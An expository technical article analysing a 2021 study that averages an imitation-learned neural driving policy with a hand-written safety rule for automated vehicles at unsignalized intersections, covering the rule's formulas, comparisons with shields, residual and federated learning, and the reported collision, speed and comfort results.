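# Averaging a neural driving policy with a hand-written safety rule at intersections

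## The driving problem at an intersection without traffic lights

A self-driving car crossing an intersection without traffic lights must decide several times a second how hard to accelerate or brake. The acceleration can come from a neural network (a function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets from examples or experience) or from a hand-written rule based on distances and speeds. The car can also compute both accelerations and apply their weighted average. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Density-Aware Federated Imitation Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Unsignalized Intersection*, used the average because they found the network alone hard to interpret and not safe enough. Whether averaging is a good solution depends on what the vehicles can do and what counts as a good crossing.

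Intersections without traffic lights are the most common kind in the United States. Some have stop or yield signs, while others, mostly on quiet rural or residential roads, have no signs at all. The US Federal Highway Administration's *About Intersection Safety* attributes about a quarter of the country's traffic deaths and half of its traffic injuries to intersections. In 2022, crashes at intersections and driveways killed 12,036 people, 4,204 of them at places with signals and the rest, nearly two thirds, at places without.

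### Crossing paths

A conflict point is a place where two vehicles' paths through the intersection cross. FHWA counts 32 potential conflicts at an ordinary intersection of two roads: 16 where paths cross, 8 where they merge and 8 where they separate. If turning is forbidden and each direction has one lane, only four remain, because each of the two north–south streams crosses each of the two east–west streams once.

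In Wu and colleagues' simulator, every vehicle goes straight and chooses only its acceleration. It also knows its own motion, exchanges data with its neighbours without delay or loss, and carries out the chosen acceleration exactly. The problem therefore excludes steering, pedestrians and faulty sensors. This simplification is drastic but not unusual. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that early learning methods for merging and intersections usually controlled only speed or acceleration, or chose among a few decisions such as "pass" and "yield".

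Two equations then describe the motion of a vehicle:

x(t+1) = x(t) − v(t)·T − ½·a(t)·T²

v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t)·T

Here v is the speed, a the acceleration and T the length of a time step, 0.1 s. The journal version of the work, *A Traffic-Aware Federated Imitation Learning Framework for Motion Control at Unsignalized Intersections* (2021), explains that x is the distance left to the conflict point. The minus signs are there because x shrinks as the car advances. Vehicles enter a 150 m lane at 10 m/s. Their speed must stay between 6 and 13 m/s and their acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s².

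If a car 30 m from the conflict point is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at the limit of 3 m/s², one step later it is 29.015 m away and moving at 9.7 m/s. Without braking, it would have been 29 m away. A single command therefore changes the car's position by 1.5 cm, and only a run of similar commands changes which car arrives when.

Suppose a second car is on the crossing road, also 30 m away and also travelling at 10 m/s. If neither car changes speed, both reach the conflict point after 3 s and collide. If one holds its speed while the other brakes to 6 m/s, the braking car arrives after about 4.6 s and is still some 9 m short when the other goes through. The simulator does not permit speeds below 6 m/s, so a car cannot stop and wait, and yielding means only arriving later. If both cars brake identically, they still collide, about 1.5 s later.

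The choice also has to come early. From 30 m before the conflict point, the two cars can arrive at most about 2.1 s apart, with one braking and the other accelerating as hard as the limits permit. From 10 m, they can arrive at most about a third of a second apart. The yielding car is then little more than 2 m away, roughly the length of one simulated vehicle, when the other car reaches the conflict point.

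Human drivers decide who goes first by following signs and custom and by watching one another. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes intersections without signals as lacking explicit right-of-way rules and so requiring implicit negotiation. That description is too strong for intersections with stop or yield signs, but it fits the simulated intersections, where no road has priority.

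Engineers commonly express the urgency of such an encounter as a time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their present speed and path. For a car following another in the same lane, this is the gap divided by the difference in speed. A car at 10 m/s that is 12 m behind one at 8 m/s has a time to collision of 6 s. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of such measures, gives 1.5 s as a common threshold for danger.

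Cars on crossing roads share no lane, so there is no gap along it to divide by their speed difference. Wu and colleagues therefore place the vehicles of the conflicting roads on an imaginary copy of the car's own lane, each at its own distance from the conflict point, so that a car on the side road appears as a car ahead or behind. Dividing the gap by the speed difference can still be misleading on this imaginary lane. If one car is 30 m from the conflict point and the other 31 m, both at 10 m/s, the speed difference is zero and the formula predicts no collision, but the cars will hit each other in about 3 s. A rule that relies on this form of time to collision must therefore also use distance. For crossing traffic, Salah and colleagues recommend a two-dimensional version, which predicts the patch of road each vehicle will occupy and returns the earliest moment at which the patches overlap.

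### Policies and how a network acquires one

A driving policy is a function that maps the traffic situation to a command. In the intersection papers, the situation is a list of the position, speed and acceleration of the car and its five closest neighbours on the imaginary lane, and the command is one acceleration. The policy can be written as a = P(s | θ), where a is the acceleration, s is the list and θ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the network. A hand-written rule is also a policy, but a person chooses its formula directly instead of leaving θ to training.

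Imitation learning trains the network to reproduce the commands of a demonstrator. The demonstrator here is the rule. Wu and colleagues let the rule drive, record each situation sᵢ with the acceleration aᵢ that the rule chose, and then adjust θ to make the average squared difference small:

L = (1/B) · Σᵢ (P(sᵢ | θ) − aᵢ)²

B is the number of recorded pairs in one round of adjustment, 48 in their experiments. The formula has no term for collisions, so the network learns to avoid them only to the extent that the rule's accelerations avoid them and the network reproduces those accelerations closely.

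A small error in L therefore doesn't guarantee safe driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard difficulty, in which a network that deviates slightly from its demonstrator can enter situations that were rare in its training data, make larger errors there, and drift further until it crashes. A rule has one advantage over a human demonstrator here, since it is a formula and can be evaluated in any situation, including those that only a network that drives badly would get into. But the recordings of Wu and colleagues come from driving by the rule itself, which rarely gets into such situations.

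Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. Training tries out different accelerations, assigns a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts θ to maximise the reward collected over time. The usual objective is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₖ is the reward k steps ahead and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A designer might penalise crashes heavily and reward progress a little.

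Li and colleagues point out that a network trained this way can in principle surpass any available demonstrator, which imitation alone gives it no reason to do. But this training requires a great deal of trial and error, and a reward that accurately reflects what the designer wants. Intersections are difficult partly because the penalty for a crash may arrive twenty or thirty steps after the acceleration that led to it, and training has to identify which of the commands in between caused the crash. Wu and colleagues preferred imitation for reasons like this.

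### What counts as a good crossing

Three measures recur in the intersection papers. The collision ratio is the number of collisions divided by the number of vehicles in the simulation:

r = n / N

The collision ratio is an obvious but coarse measure of safety. If each crash counts once, a ratio of 0.4 can mean that 80% of the vehicles crashed, because a crash can involve two vehicles. A ratio of zero also doesn't prove that crashes can't happen. After 1,000 vehicles without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming that crashes are independent.

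More importantly, the ratio is the same whether two cars clear each other by 10 m or by 10 cm. This is why road engineers have long counted conflicts as well as crashes. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model Overview* defines a conflict as a situation in which two road users will probably collide unless one of them takes evasive action. It notes that conflict frequency correlates with the risk of collisions, which are too rare to study quickly. Near misses are the most severe conflicts. One way to detect them is to measure the post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving the conflict area and the other entering it. In the example above, where one car held its speed and the other braked from 30 m, this time is about 1.4 s.

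Neither the collision ratio nor these times measure the severity of a crash. *Surrogate Safety Measures from Traffic Simulation Models*, a study that FHWA sponsored, proposes recording the maximum speed and the speed difference of the vehicles in each conflict as well as the times. Speed matters even within the simulator's narrow limits, because a car at 13 m/s has 4.7 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 m/s.

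Efficiency is measured by average speed, with L now the length of the road and tᵢ the travel time of vehicle i:

v̄ = (1/N) · Σᵢ L / tᵢ

Because the simulator keeps every vehicle's speed between 6 and 13 m/s, average speed can vary little, and a small difference in it can matter more than it seems to. Average speed also doesn't show how delay is distributed among vehicles. Two cars that each cover 150 m at 9.5 m/s spend a total of 31.6 s on the road. If one drives at 6 m/s and the other at 13 m/s, their average speed is the same, but the total rises to 36.5 s.

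Discomfort is the sum of squared jerk over a trip, averaged over vehicles. Jerk, written j, is the rate at which acceleration changes:

J = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₜ jᵢ(t)²

The journal version calls this quantity "average jerk", which is unfortunate because the name omits the squaring, which strongly affects the result. Suppose a car goes from coasting to braking at 3 m/s² in a single step of 0.1 s. The jerk has a magnitude of 30 m/s³ and contributes 900 to the sum. If the same change is spread over ten steps, the jerk is 3 m/s³ at each step, and the total contribution is ten times 9, or 90. The measure therefore penalizes abrupt switching very heavily but doesn't penalize steady braking, however hard.

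Passengers do not seem to find higher jerk less comfortable. In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023), 23 people in a moving driving simulator rated 136 short pushes in four directions. Discomfort rose with peak acceleration, but pushes with higher jerk, which were also shorter, were rated more comfortable. This evidence is limited because the pushes came one at a time and never exceeded 2 m/s², and a car that switches repeatedly between braking and accelerating for ten seconds may well feel different. Still, it is a reason to read J as a measure of smoothness, and only loosely as one of comfort.

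### Network, rule, or both

Suppose the network commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² and the rule commands braking at 3 m/s². A weighted output executes a weighted average of the two commands, so if the network's weight ε is 0.5, the car brakes at 1 m/s². A shield checks the network's command and, if it fails, changes it only as much as needed to pass. If the check requires braking at 2 m/s² or harder, the car brakes at 2 m/s². A fallback controller takes over completely when a monitor flags the network as unsafe or unreliable, and if the rule is the fallback, the car brakes at 3 m/s². End-to-end learning executes the network's command without a rule, so the car accelerates. Of the three arrangements that use a rule, only the average brakes less than the check requires, although the rule alone would have braked enough.

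The phrase "end-to-end" has at least two uses in this literature. Wu and colleagues apply it to a network that turns measured positions, speeds and accelerations into one acceleration. In the car industry it usually refers to a much larger system. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with the traditional modular design, in which separate components process the sensor data, detect and locate objects, plan a path, and work the pedals and steering. An end-to-end system in this sense learns these stages together, from camera images or other sensor data to driving commands or a planned path.

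Guan and colleagues call the term "end-to-end" overloaded, and their own definition is broad enough to include systems that retain a safety filter. A system can therefore be end-to-end in the industry's sense and still have a rule acting on its output. The intersection network receives every neighbour's exact position and speed and doesn't have to detect cars in images, so a low collision ratio is no evidence of how a camera-based system would perform at the same crossing.

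## How the weighted output is computed

In Wu and colleagues' design, the rule combines the distances, speeds and accelerations on the imaginary lane into one number, the safety value, and divides it by a constant to get an acceleration. A small network, trained to reproduce the rule's commands, separately computes a second acceleration from the same traffic. The car executes the average of the two. The journal version keeps the design and its constants and explains some steps more clearly.

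### Placing crossing cars on one lane

With a virtual lane, a rule designed for cars in a queue can also be applied to cars on crossing roads. Each real lane has its own virtual copy, on which every car is placed at its actual distance from the conflict point. If one car is 40 m from that point and a car on the side road is 35 m from it, the side-road car appears 5 m ahead of the first car.

A car's neighbours on the virtual lane can differ from its neighbours on the road. *A Traffic-Aware Federated Imitation Learning Framework for Motion Control at Unsignalized Intersections* gives the example of car A2, which appears on the virtual lane between a car from lane B and a car from lane D, so its closest vehicle is one of those two rather than A1, the car on its own road.

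Two cars can collide on the virtual lane without colliding on the road. Suppose the car at 40 m is driving at 12 m/s and the side-road car at 35 m is driving at 6 m/s. The faster car draws level on the virtual lane after 0.83 s, when both cars are still 30 m from the conflict point and cannot touch. At constant speeds, it would pass the point after 3.3 s, with the other car still 15 m away. A time to collision computed on the virtual lane in effect measures how soon the order of the cars will change, so it can give a false alarm as well as miss a real crash.

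### The safety value

The safety value S is a sum of three terms, and a higher value is meant to indicate a safer situation. The distance term depends on d, the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle on the virtual lane, ahead or behind:

S_distance = log((d/10)¹⁰) = 10 · log(d/10)

The papers don't give the base of the logarithm. The examples here use the natural logarithm, which is the default in Python, the simulator's language. The term is then 0 at 10 m, about +6.9 at 20 m and about −6.9 at 5 m.

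The time term depends on t, the time to collision with the nearest vehicle in seconds:

S_time = −(1.5 / tanh t)² if 0 < t < 1, and 2 otherwise

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. For small t, tanh t is almost equal to t, so the term falls steeply as the collision approaches. The term is −3.9 just below 1 s, −10.5 at 0.5 s and about −58 at 0.2 s.

The acceleration term concerns the vehicle in front, which is at distance d_f and has acceleration a_f:

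S_acceleration = 0.2 · a_f · log(min(d_f/d₀, 1.5)¹²)

Here d₀ is a threshold distance whose value is missing from the papers' lists of constants. The term is zero when the vehicle in front holds its speed. If that vehicle is closer than d₀, the logarithm is negative, so its braking raises the safety value, which is puzzling because braking makes the car behind less safe. At half the threshold distance, for example, braking at 3 m/s² adds about 5 points. Beyond the threshold, braking lowers the safety value, as expected.

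The rule adds the three terms, limits the sum to between −20 and 20, and divides by 3. Apart from a complication about the sign, the command is therefore

a_rule = S / 3

The acceleration the rule computes can reach 6.7 m/s² in either direction, more than twice what the simulator permits, so the rule often commands full braking or full acceleration. When no collision is due within a second and the vehicle in front holds its speed, the rule brakes fully if the nearest vehicle is within 3.3 m, commands zero acceleration at 8.2 m, and accelerates fully beyond about 20 m. These distances assume natural logarithms. With base 10 they would be 0.8 m, 6.3 m and 50 m, so anyone reproducing the rule needs to know the base, which the paper does not state.

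The time term also drops abruptly, from 2 to −3.9, when the time to collision falls below 1 s. This lowers the commanded acceleration by about 2 m/s² in a single step, which adds about 384 to the sum of squared jerk. According to the journal version, thresholds like this cause the rule's rough ride.

In another example, a vehicle is 5 m away on the virtual lane, the time to collision is 0.5 s, and the vehicle in front holds its speed. (If the 5 m separates the centres of two vehicles, each 2 m long, the gap is 3 m and the speed difference is 6 m/s.) The distance term is −6.9, the time term is −10.5 and the acceleration term is zero. The safety value is about −17.5, which gives an acceleration of −5.8 m/s², but the simulator limits this to −3 m/s².

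### An unresolved sign

The complication is that Wu and colleagues print the last step of the rule as two cases:

a_rule = |S/3| if d_f ≤ d_b

a_rule = S/3 if d_f > d_b

Here d_b is the distance to the vehicle behind, and the vertical bars denote absolute value. If the nearer vehicle in the example is in front, the printed formula gives +5.8 m/s² and the car accelerates towards it. If the nearer vehicle is behind, the car brakes in front of it. The two cases agree when S is positive, so the problem arises only in dangerous situations.

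As printed, the rule pushes two cars closer together when they are too close on the virtual lane. Swapping the two cases would give a sensible rule, in which the car behind brakes and the car in front accelerates, so that they move apart.

The same formula appears in an earlier paper by the group, *A Multi-intersection Vehicular Cooperative Control based on End-Edge-Cloud Computing* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The journal version of the 2021 work lists the same two cases in the same order, without explanation. A misprint seems likely, because the rule reportedly caused no collisions in the simulator, which is hard to believe if it made the car speed up towards a close vehicle ahead. This can't be settled from the papers, but the simulator's code, linked in the journal version, would show which formula the experiments used. On the sensible reading, the rule brakes for a nearer vehicle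 in front, and the command in the example is −3 m/s².

### The network and the average

The network receives 18 numbers, three for the car and three for each of its five neighbours. Two layers of 64 units each process them, and a final unit produces the acceleration. The network is small by current standards, with about 5,400 parameters. Its last step applies tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by 3. This keeps the network's acceleration within the simulator's limits, which the rule's formula can exceed.

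Ten times a second, each car can send a record of its situation and the rule's command to a computer at the intersection, which trains the network. To reduce communication, Wu and colleagues also tried sending only the more informative records. The car runs the current network alongside the rule and sends a record only if the squared difference between their commands exceeds a threshold. The computer sets this threshold from its latest batch of 48 records. To discard 10% of records, it uses roughly the fifth smallest squared difference in the batch, so the training data leave out situations in which the network already imitates the rule well.

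Nothing in this procedure refers to the average. Training fits the network as if it were going to drive alone, and Wu and colleagues combine its command with the rule's afterwards:

a = ε · a_network + (1 − ε) · a_rule

They set the network weight ε to 0.5 in every situation. In the example, where the rule commands −3 m/s², a network command of −1 m/s² gives

0.5 · (−1) + 0.5 · (−3) = −2 m/s²

The car brakes less than the rule commands and more than the network commands. If the network mistakenly commands full acceleration, +3 m/s², the weighted output is 0 and the car does not brake, even though the nearest vehicle is half a second from a collision on the virtual lane.

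These figures assume that the simulator limits the rule's command before averaging. The papers don't specify the order, which affects the result. If the average used the unlimited −5.8 m/s², a network command of −1 would give −3.4, which the limit would turn into full braking. A network command of +3 would give −1.4. In the most dangerous situations, a rule that can exceed the limits therefore has more influence than its nominal weight of one half suggests.

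Rearranging the formula makes the role of ε clearer:

a = a_rule + ε · (a_network − a_rule)

The difference in brackets is how far the network's command departs from the rule's. Because the rule is also the demonstrator, this difference is the imitation error. The car executes the rule's command plus a fraction ε of the error, so at ε = 0.5 the error is half what it would be if the network drove alone, and the squared error is a quarter. In the example, the network command of −1 m/s² differs from the rule's by 2 m/s², and the executed command differs by 1 m/s². For the network command of +3 m/s², these differences are 6 and 3 m/s².

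This halving applies to one command in one situation. Changing a command also changes the situations the car meets later, and the network may imitate the rule better or worse in those, so the car's eventual distance from where the rule would have taken it won't necessarily halve.

The rearranged formula also implies that the network changes the driving only where it fails to copy the rule. If it imitated the rule perfectly, the average would equal the rule's command for every value of ε. Some failures to copy the rule are useful. For instance, the network may smooth over the rule's jump at 1 s. If its command stays constant while the rule's drops by 2 m/s², the average drops by only 1 m/s², and the contribution to the squared jerk falls from about 384 to 96. But the formula keeps half of any deviation from the rule, including a failure to brake.

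### The earlier design with two networks

The average with ε = 0.5 replaced a more complicated arrangement, in which Jiang and colleagues combined the rule, which ran on each car, with two neural networks. One network ran on a computer at the intersection, and the other ran on a central computer that oversaw a grid of nine intersections. They trained both networks using reinforcement learning, with speed as the reward, so neither was an imitation of the rule.

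The networks sent commands to only some cars. The intersection's computer selected the cars with the lowest safety values, and the central computer selected cars in stretches of road that were unusually crowded or unusually empty. A car that received no command from either network followed the rule alone.

For a car that received both commands, the calculation had two steps:

a₁ = max(a_intersection, a_rule) if both have the same sign, and a_rule otherwise

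a = 0.8 · a₁ + 0.2 · a_central

The car takes the maximum of the two acceleration commands, one from the intersection's network and one from the on-board rule. Braking is negative acceleration, so when both commands are to brake, the car takes the softer one (−1 rather than −3). When both are to accelerate, it takes the harder one. The network can therefore make a car faster than the rule would, but never slower. This makes sense if the aim is to improve on a cautious rule's speed, but it fits less well with the paper's description of the on-board rule as the last defence against collisions.

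The sign test can also make the output change abruptly. Suppose the rule commands −3 m/s². If the intersection's network commands −0.1, the signs agree and a₁ is −0.1, which is almost no braking. If the network commands +0.1, the signs differ and a₁ is −3, which is full braking. A change of 0.2 m/s² in the network's command changes the output by 2.9 m/s². A weighted average with ε = 0.5 would change only from −1.55 to −1.45.

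An ordinary weighted average combines a₁ with the central network's command, which has a weight of 0.2. On its own, the central network can do limited harm. If a₁ is −3 and the network commands +3, the car still brakes at 1.8 m/s². But if the first step has already weakened the braking, the two networks together can override the rule completely. With a₁ at −0.1 and the central command at +3, the car accelerates at about 0.5 m/s² while the rule commands full braking.

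The 2021 papers no longer use the sign test, the maximum or the central driving network. Their lists of constants still include the "fusion factor" of 0.2, but none of their formulas uses it.

### Adding a learned correction

The rearranged formula, with its correction to the rule's command, resembles residual learning, in which a network learns what to add to an existing controller. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, use the formula

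a = a_base + f(s)

where a_base is the existing controller's command and f(s) is the network's output in situation s. The same network output has a different meaning here. Suppose the rule commands −3 m/s² and the network outputs 0. In residual learning the car brakes at 3 m/s², because zero means no correction. In a weighted average with ε = 0.5 it brakes at 1.5 m/s², because zero means coasting.

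Training also has a different purpose. Silver and colleagues start with a correction of zero, so the original controller's actions are unchanged at first, and then use reinforcement learning to find corrections that earn more reward. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm must push a block to a target. The controller was designed for a friction coefficient of 1.0 and pushes the block off the table when the coefficient is 0.18. After a million simulated steps, the learned correction compensates for the lower friction. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) uses the same sum but records only the learned part as the network's action, so training treats the hand-written controller as part of the environment.

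Residual learning trains the network to improve on the controller. Wu and colleagues' network instead learns to copy the rule, and its error would be smallest if the correction were always zero.

Some methods lie between the two. Many versions of residual learning multiply the correction by a fixed factor, according to Trumpp, Hoornaert and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization*. Their own method, for racing cars at one-tenth scale, gradually removes the original controller during training. With the network weight again written ε, the central value around which the program samples each command is

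(1 − ε) · a_base + max(ε, ε₀) · a_network

where ε₀ is a fixed minimum for the network's share and ε rises steadily from 0 to 1. Once ε exceeds ε₀, this is exactly a weighted average. The network, however, learns while the average is driving, and can adapt to the controller's shrinking contribution. At the end ε is 1 and the network drives alone. Trumpp and colleagues want to remove the controller partly because it must know the car's position on the track, which is costly to compute on a real car. Wu and colleagues keep the rule permanently.

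### Choosing at random

A formula can also look like a weighted average of commands when it describes a random choice. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write a mixture of a demonstrator π* and a trained policy π̂ as

βπ* + (1 − β)π̂

They mean that the demonstrator chooses the command a fraction β of the time. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states explicitly that at each step the program executes the demonstrator's command with probability β and the network's otherwise, so it never averages the two.

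Suppose the rule commands −3 m/s², the network commands +3 m/s², and one of the two is chosen at random at each step with equal probability. The average acceleration is zero, the same as with a weighted output at ε = 0.5, but at every step the car either brakes or accelerates at 3 m/s². Each switch between the two adds 3,600 to the sum of squared jerk. If the two commands stay the same for a second, the random choices typically leave the car's speed about 1 m/s above or below its starting value, while the weighted output leaves it unchanged.

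Ross and colleagues use the random choice to collect training data, and their final policy drives alone. They are concerned about the drift that can follow a small imitation error. A policy that errs with probability p in the situations the demonstrator encounters can make as many as T²p mistakes over T steps, instead of the Tp one might expect. They therefore let the trained policy influence where the system goes, record what the demonstrator would have done there, and train again on all the data. Wu and colleagues in effect keep β = 1 throughout, although their rule could easily have supplied the commands this procedure needs.

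Random mixing is less attractive as a permanent way to drive. Ross and colleagues criticise an earlier method whose final controller chooses at random among several trained policies, because some of the policies are worse than others and the controller may be unstable. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method that randomly chooses either the demonstrator or the learner to control each block of several steps. Training adjusts the demonstrator's share along with the learner's parameters.

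### Averaging the networks themselves

Wu and colleagues also use a second weighted average during training, which combines networks rather than commands. They train a separate network at each of four simulated intersections, which have 300, 900, 1,500 and 2,100 vehicles per lane per hour. Each network learns from its own intersection's traffic, and the raw records stay there, which is meant to protect privacy. A central computer receives only the networks' parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them), averages them with weights of 1:3:5:7, and sends the result back for more training. The busiest intersection contributes about 44% of the average.

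This is a version of federated averaging, which *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced for data held on phones and similar devices. Averaging networks' parameters can give a different result from averaging their commands. Suppose two small networks each multiply a positive input by one parameter and then by another. The first has parameters 2 and 0.5, and the second has 0.5 and 2, so both return the input unchanged, and so does the average of their outputs. Averaging their parameters gives a network with parameters 1.25 and 1.25, which multiplies the input by about 1.56.

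McMahan and colleagues found that this can be a serious problem in practice. They trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 examples. The averaged network was bad when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either original. Federated averaging therefore starts every round of training from a shared network.

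Wu and colleagues' printed update formula mistakenly combines two versions of this method. One version averages the gradients, which indicate how to change the parameters, and subtracts a small multiple of that average from the old parameters. The other replaces the old parameters with the average of the newly trained ones. The printed formula instead subtracts a small multiple of the averaged parameters. If all four intersections returned the network unchanged, the central computer should keep it, but the printed formula would shrink every parameter slightly. Wu and colleagues describe the operation as a weighted averaging of the models, so they probably used the ordinary replacement in their experiments.

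## What the weighting did to collisions, speed and comfort

Wu and colleagues justify averaging in one sentence, but their reasoning depends on three premises: the rule avoids collisions, the network drives more smoothly or faster than the rule, and an average of the two commands keeps both advantages. If all three are true, a car that executes the average should cross as safely as the rule does, with a better ride or in less time. The third premise is largely a matter of theory, but the group's simulations from 2020 and 2021 test the first two.

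Jiang and colleagues give no proof of the first premise, that a rule-based scheme "can entirely guarantee safety", but the simulations support it. *A Traffic-Aware Federated Imitation Learning Framework for Motion Control at Unsignalized Intersections*, the journal version of the 2021 work, reports that the rule alone had no collisions at any traffic flow from 300 to 2,100 vehicles per lane per hour. At the highest flow, a car enters each lane every 1.7 s on average, and one reaches each conflict point every 0.86 s. In the 2020 simulations of a single intersection, a method that optimises arrival times produced collisions above 900 vehicles per lane per hour, and a reinforcement-learning method from the same group did so above 1,500.

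### Network alone against weighted output

In the 2021 experiment, cars arrived at random times. Each of the four intersections' networks was trained on a single traffic flow. Wu and colleagues tested the networks across the whole range of flows, both alone and averaged with the rule at ε = 0.5. They present most of the results as curves. The only table that compares the network alone with the weighted output comes from their test of discarding training records to reduce communication, so each of its four networks learned from a slightly different share of the data.

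| Records discarded | Collision ratio: network | Collision ratio: weighted output | Discomfort: network | Discomfort: weighted output | Speed: network (m/s) | Speed: weighted output (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 0% | 21.55 | 137.15 | 12.22 | 12.21 |
| 2% | 39% | 0% | 13.08 | 113.23 | 12.06 | 12.21 |
| 5% | 44% | 0% | 11.11 | 108.83 | 12.06 | 12.19 |
| 10% | 42% | 0% | 23.85 | 130.83 | 12.24 | 12.26 |

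Averaging the policy with the rule removed every collision, but discomfort rose by a factor of between 5.5 and 9.8. Speed hardly changed. Where the difference was largest, the weighted output was 0.15 m/s faster, which saves about 0.15 s on the 150 m lane.

The weighting could raise or lower speed only slightly. A car that enters at 10 m/s, accelerates at the limit of 3 m/s² and then holds the maximum of 13 m/s averages 12.9 m/s over the lane. All eight speeds in the table are 94% or 95% of that average.

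The discomfort figures are easier to judge against a simple case. Imagine a car that ignores all other traffic. It raises its acceleration steadily to 1.2 m/s² over two and a half seconds, lowers it to zero over the next two and a half, and stays at 13 m/s. Its discomfort is about 11.5 and its average speed 12.4 m/s. The network trained with 5% of records discarded had a discomfort of 11.11, so it drove no more roughly than a car that makes no attempt to avoid anyone. That leaves very little room for evasive braking, and this network also had the highest collision ratio of the four. (If the simulator removes cars when they crash, their shortened trips would also lower the figure. The papers don't mention what happens to them.)

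Wu and colleagues noticed the same trade-off, writing that models with higher collision ratios are more comfortable and vice versa. They call the models that collide more "more conservative", although that term usually suggests safer driving. At least some of the network's smoothness therefore comes from failing to brake when it should, and an average that restores the braking must lose that part of the smoothness.

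### The claimed gains from imitation

Elsewhere in the paper, Wu and colleagues state that imitation taught the network to avoid collisions and that it reduced discomfort by 55.71%, but both claims are hard to reconcile with the table.

The 55.71% compares the network with the rule, whereas the table compares the network with the weighted output. The ride could become smoother when the network replaces the rule and rougher again when the rule gets half the weight, but the sizes of these changes are hard to reconcile. If the 55.71% applied to the four networks in the table, the rule's discomfort would be between 25 and 54, and the weighted output would be 2.4 to 4.3 times as rough as the rule. That cannot happen on the same trip, because the jerk of an average is the average of the two jerks, and its sum of squares cannot exceed the larger of the two sums, which here is the rule's. The weighted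 output does lead cars into different situations from the rule, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The 55.71% more probably comes from other networks or other traffic. The journal version's description of the rule as having the highest discomfort also supports this. Neither version gives the traffic flow behind the table, so a reader can't match the table to the rule's curve in the plots. There is therefore no numerical comparison of the weighted output's discomfort with the rule's in the same traffic, which is the comparison that matters most for the argument.

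The claim about collisions has a similar problem. In the plotted results, only the network trained in the lightest traffic crashed, and only at a "small ratio" when tested in heavy traffic. Wu and colleagues sensibly explain that at 300 vehicles per lane per hour, the gaps between cars are wide, so the recordings contain few close encounters and the network learns little about them. But the table lists collision ratios of 36% to 44%, which are not small.

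Discarding records might be responsible for the high collision ratios, and Wu and colleagues suggest as much when they write that the networks in the table have a "higher collision rate and comfort". Yet the network that lost only 1% of its records already had a collision ratio of 36%. Losing so few records, all of which it could already imitate well, should not make a nearly collision-free driver collide that often. A result for a network trained on all the records would have settled the question, but the table has none. The table does show that averaging helped four poor imitators, though it is less clear how often a good imitator would need that help.

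### What the journal version changes

The journal version prints the same table but interprets it differently. It drops the remark about higher collision ratios and now concludes that discarding records did not degrade performance. It also replaces the figure of 55.71% with the statement that imitation significantly reduces jerk compared with the rule.

A central computer also combines the four intersections' networks into one, giving more weight to networks from busier intersections. The combined network had no collisions without the rule, and according to the paper it needs no correction. It was also up to 41.37% lower in discomfort than networks trained on a single traffic flow, though slightly slower. If these results hold, the best policy in the experiment was a network without the rule, and averaging it with the rule, which gives a rougher ride, would probably have reduced comfort without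 improving safety.

The argument for averaging therefore applies when the network is too unsafe to drive alone but close enough to the rule that giving the rule half the weight corrects it. In the 2021 experiment, half the weight was too little to correct one of the networks.

### The network that the rule could not rescue

As a benchmark, Wu and colleagues also trained networks by reinforcement learning and averaged them with the rule in the same way. The networks trained on a single flow crashed often, even when averaged with the rule. The journal version states that their poor safety "exceeds the correction ability of rules".

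Judging from the formula, this may be because averaging at ε = 0.5 only halves the distance between the network's command and the rule's. Training by imitation shrinks this distance, even when it does so badly. In reinforcement learning, the reward doesn't include the rule, so nothing pushes the network to shrink the distance.

An example shows how much distance the average can tolerate. Two cars on crossing roads are both 30 m from the conflict point and travelling at 10 m/s. One holds its speed, and the rule commands the other to brake at 3 m/s². Suppose that the second car's network command stays the same throughout:

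- If the network also commands −3 m/s², the second car is still 9.3 m from the conflict point when the first car reaches it.
- If the network commands zero, the car brakes at 1.5 m/s² and is 6.7 m away.
- If the network commands +1.5 m/s², the car brakes at 0.75 m/s² and is 3.4 m away.
- If the network commands +3 m/s², the car doesn't brake, and the two collide.

A network that always commanded zero here would crash every time if it drove alone, but averaging its command with the rule's would prevent every crash. This is how the collision ratio can fall from 44% to zero even though the rule has only half the weight. The same correction fails when a network commands full acceleration at the wrong moment, because that command is too far from the rule's. This explanation accounts for both results, but it is an inference, because neither version reports how far the reinforcement-learning networks'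 commands were from the rule's.

It also helps explain why reinforcement learning caused no such trouble in the 2020 design. If the intersection's network commanded acceleration while the rule commanded braking, the car ignored that network. The central network, with a weight of only 0.2, could cancel braking gentler than 0.75 m/s² but only weaken harder braking. The 2020 networks also learned while the rule was acting on the cars, whereas the 2021 formula combines the network with the rule only after training.

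### Does a network drive more smoothly?

The second premise need not hold. A network computes a continuous function, but that function can be very steep, and the 2021 simulator does not limit how fast the acceleration changes. A network could command full braking at one step and full acceleration at the next, a jerk of 60 m/s³. People often take the premise for granted, perhaps because a rule has thresholds and a network's function is continuous.

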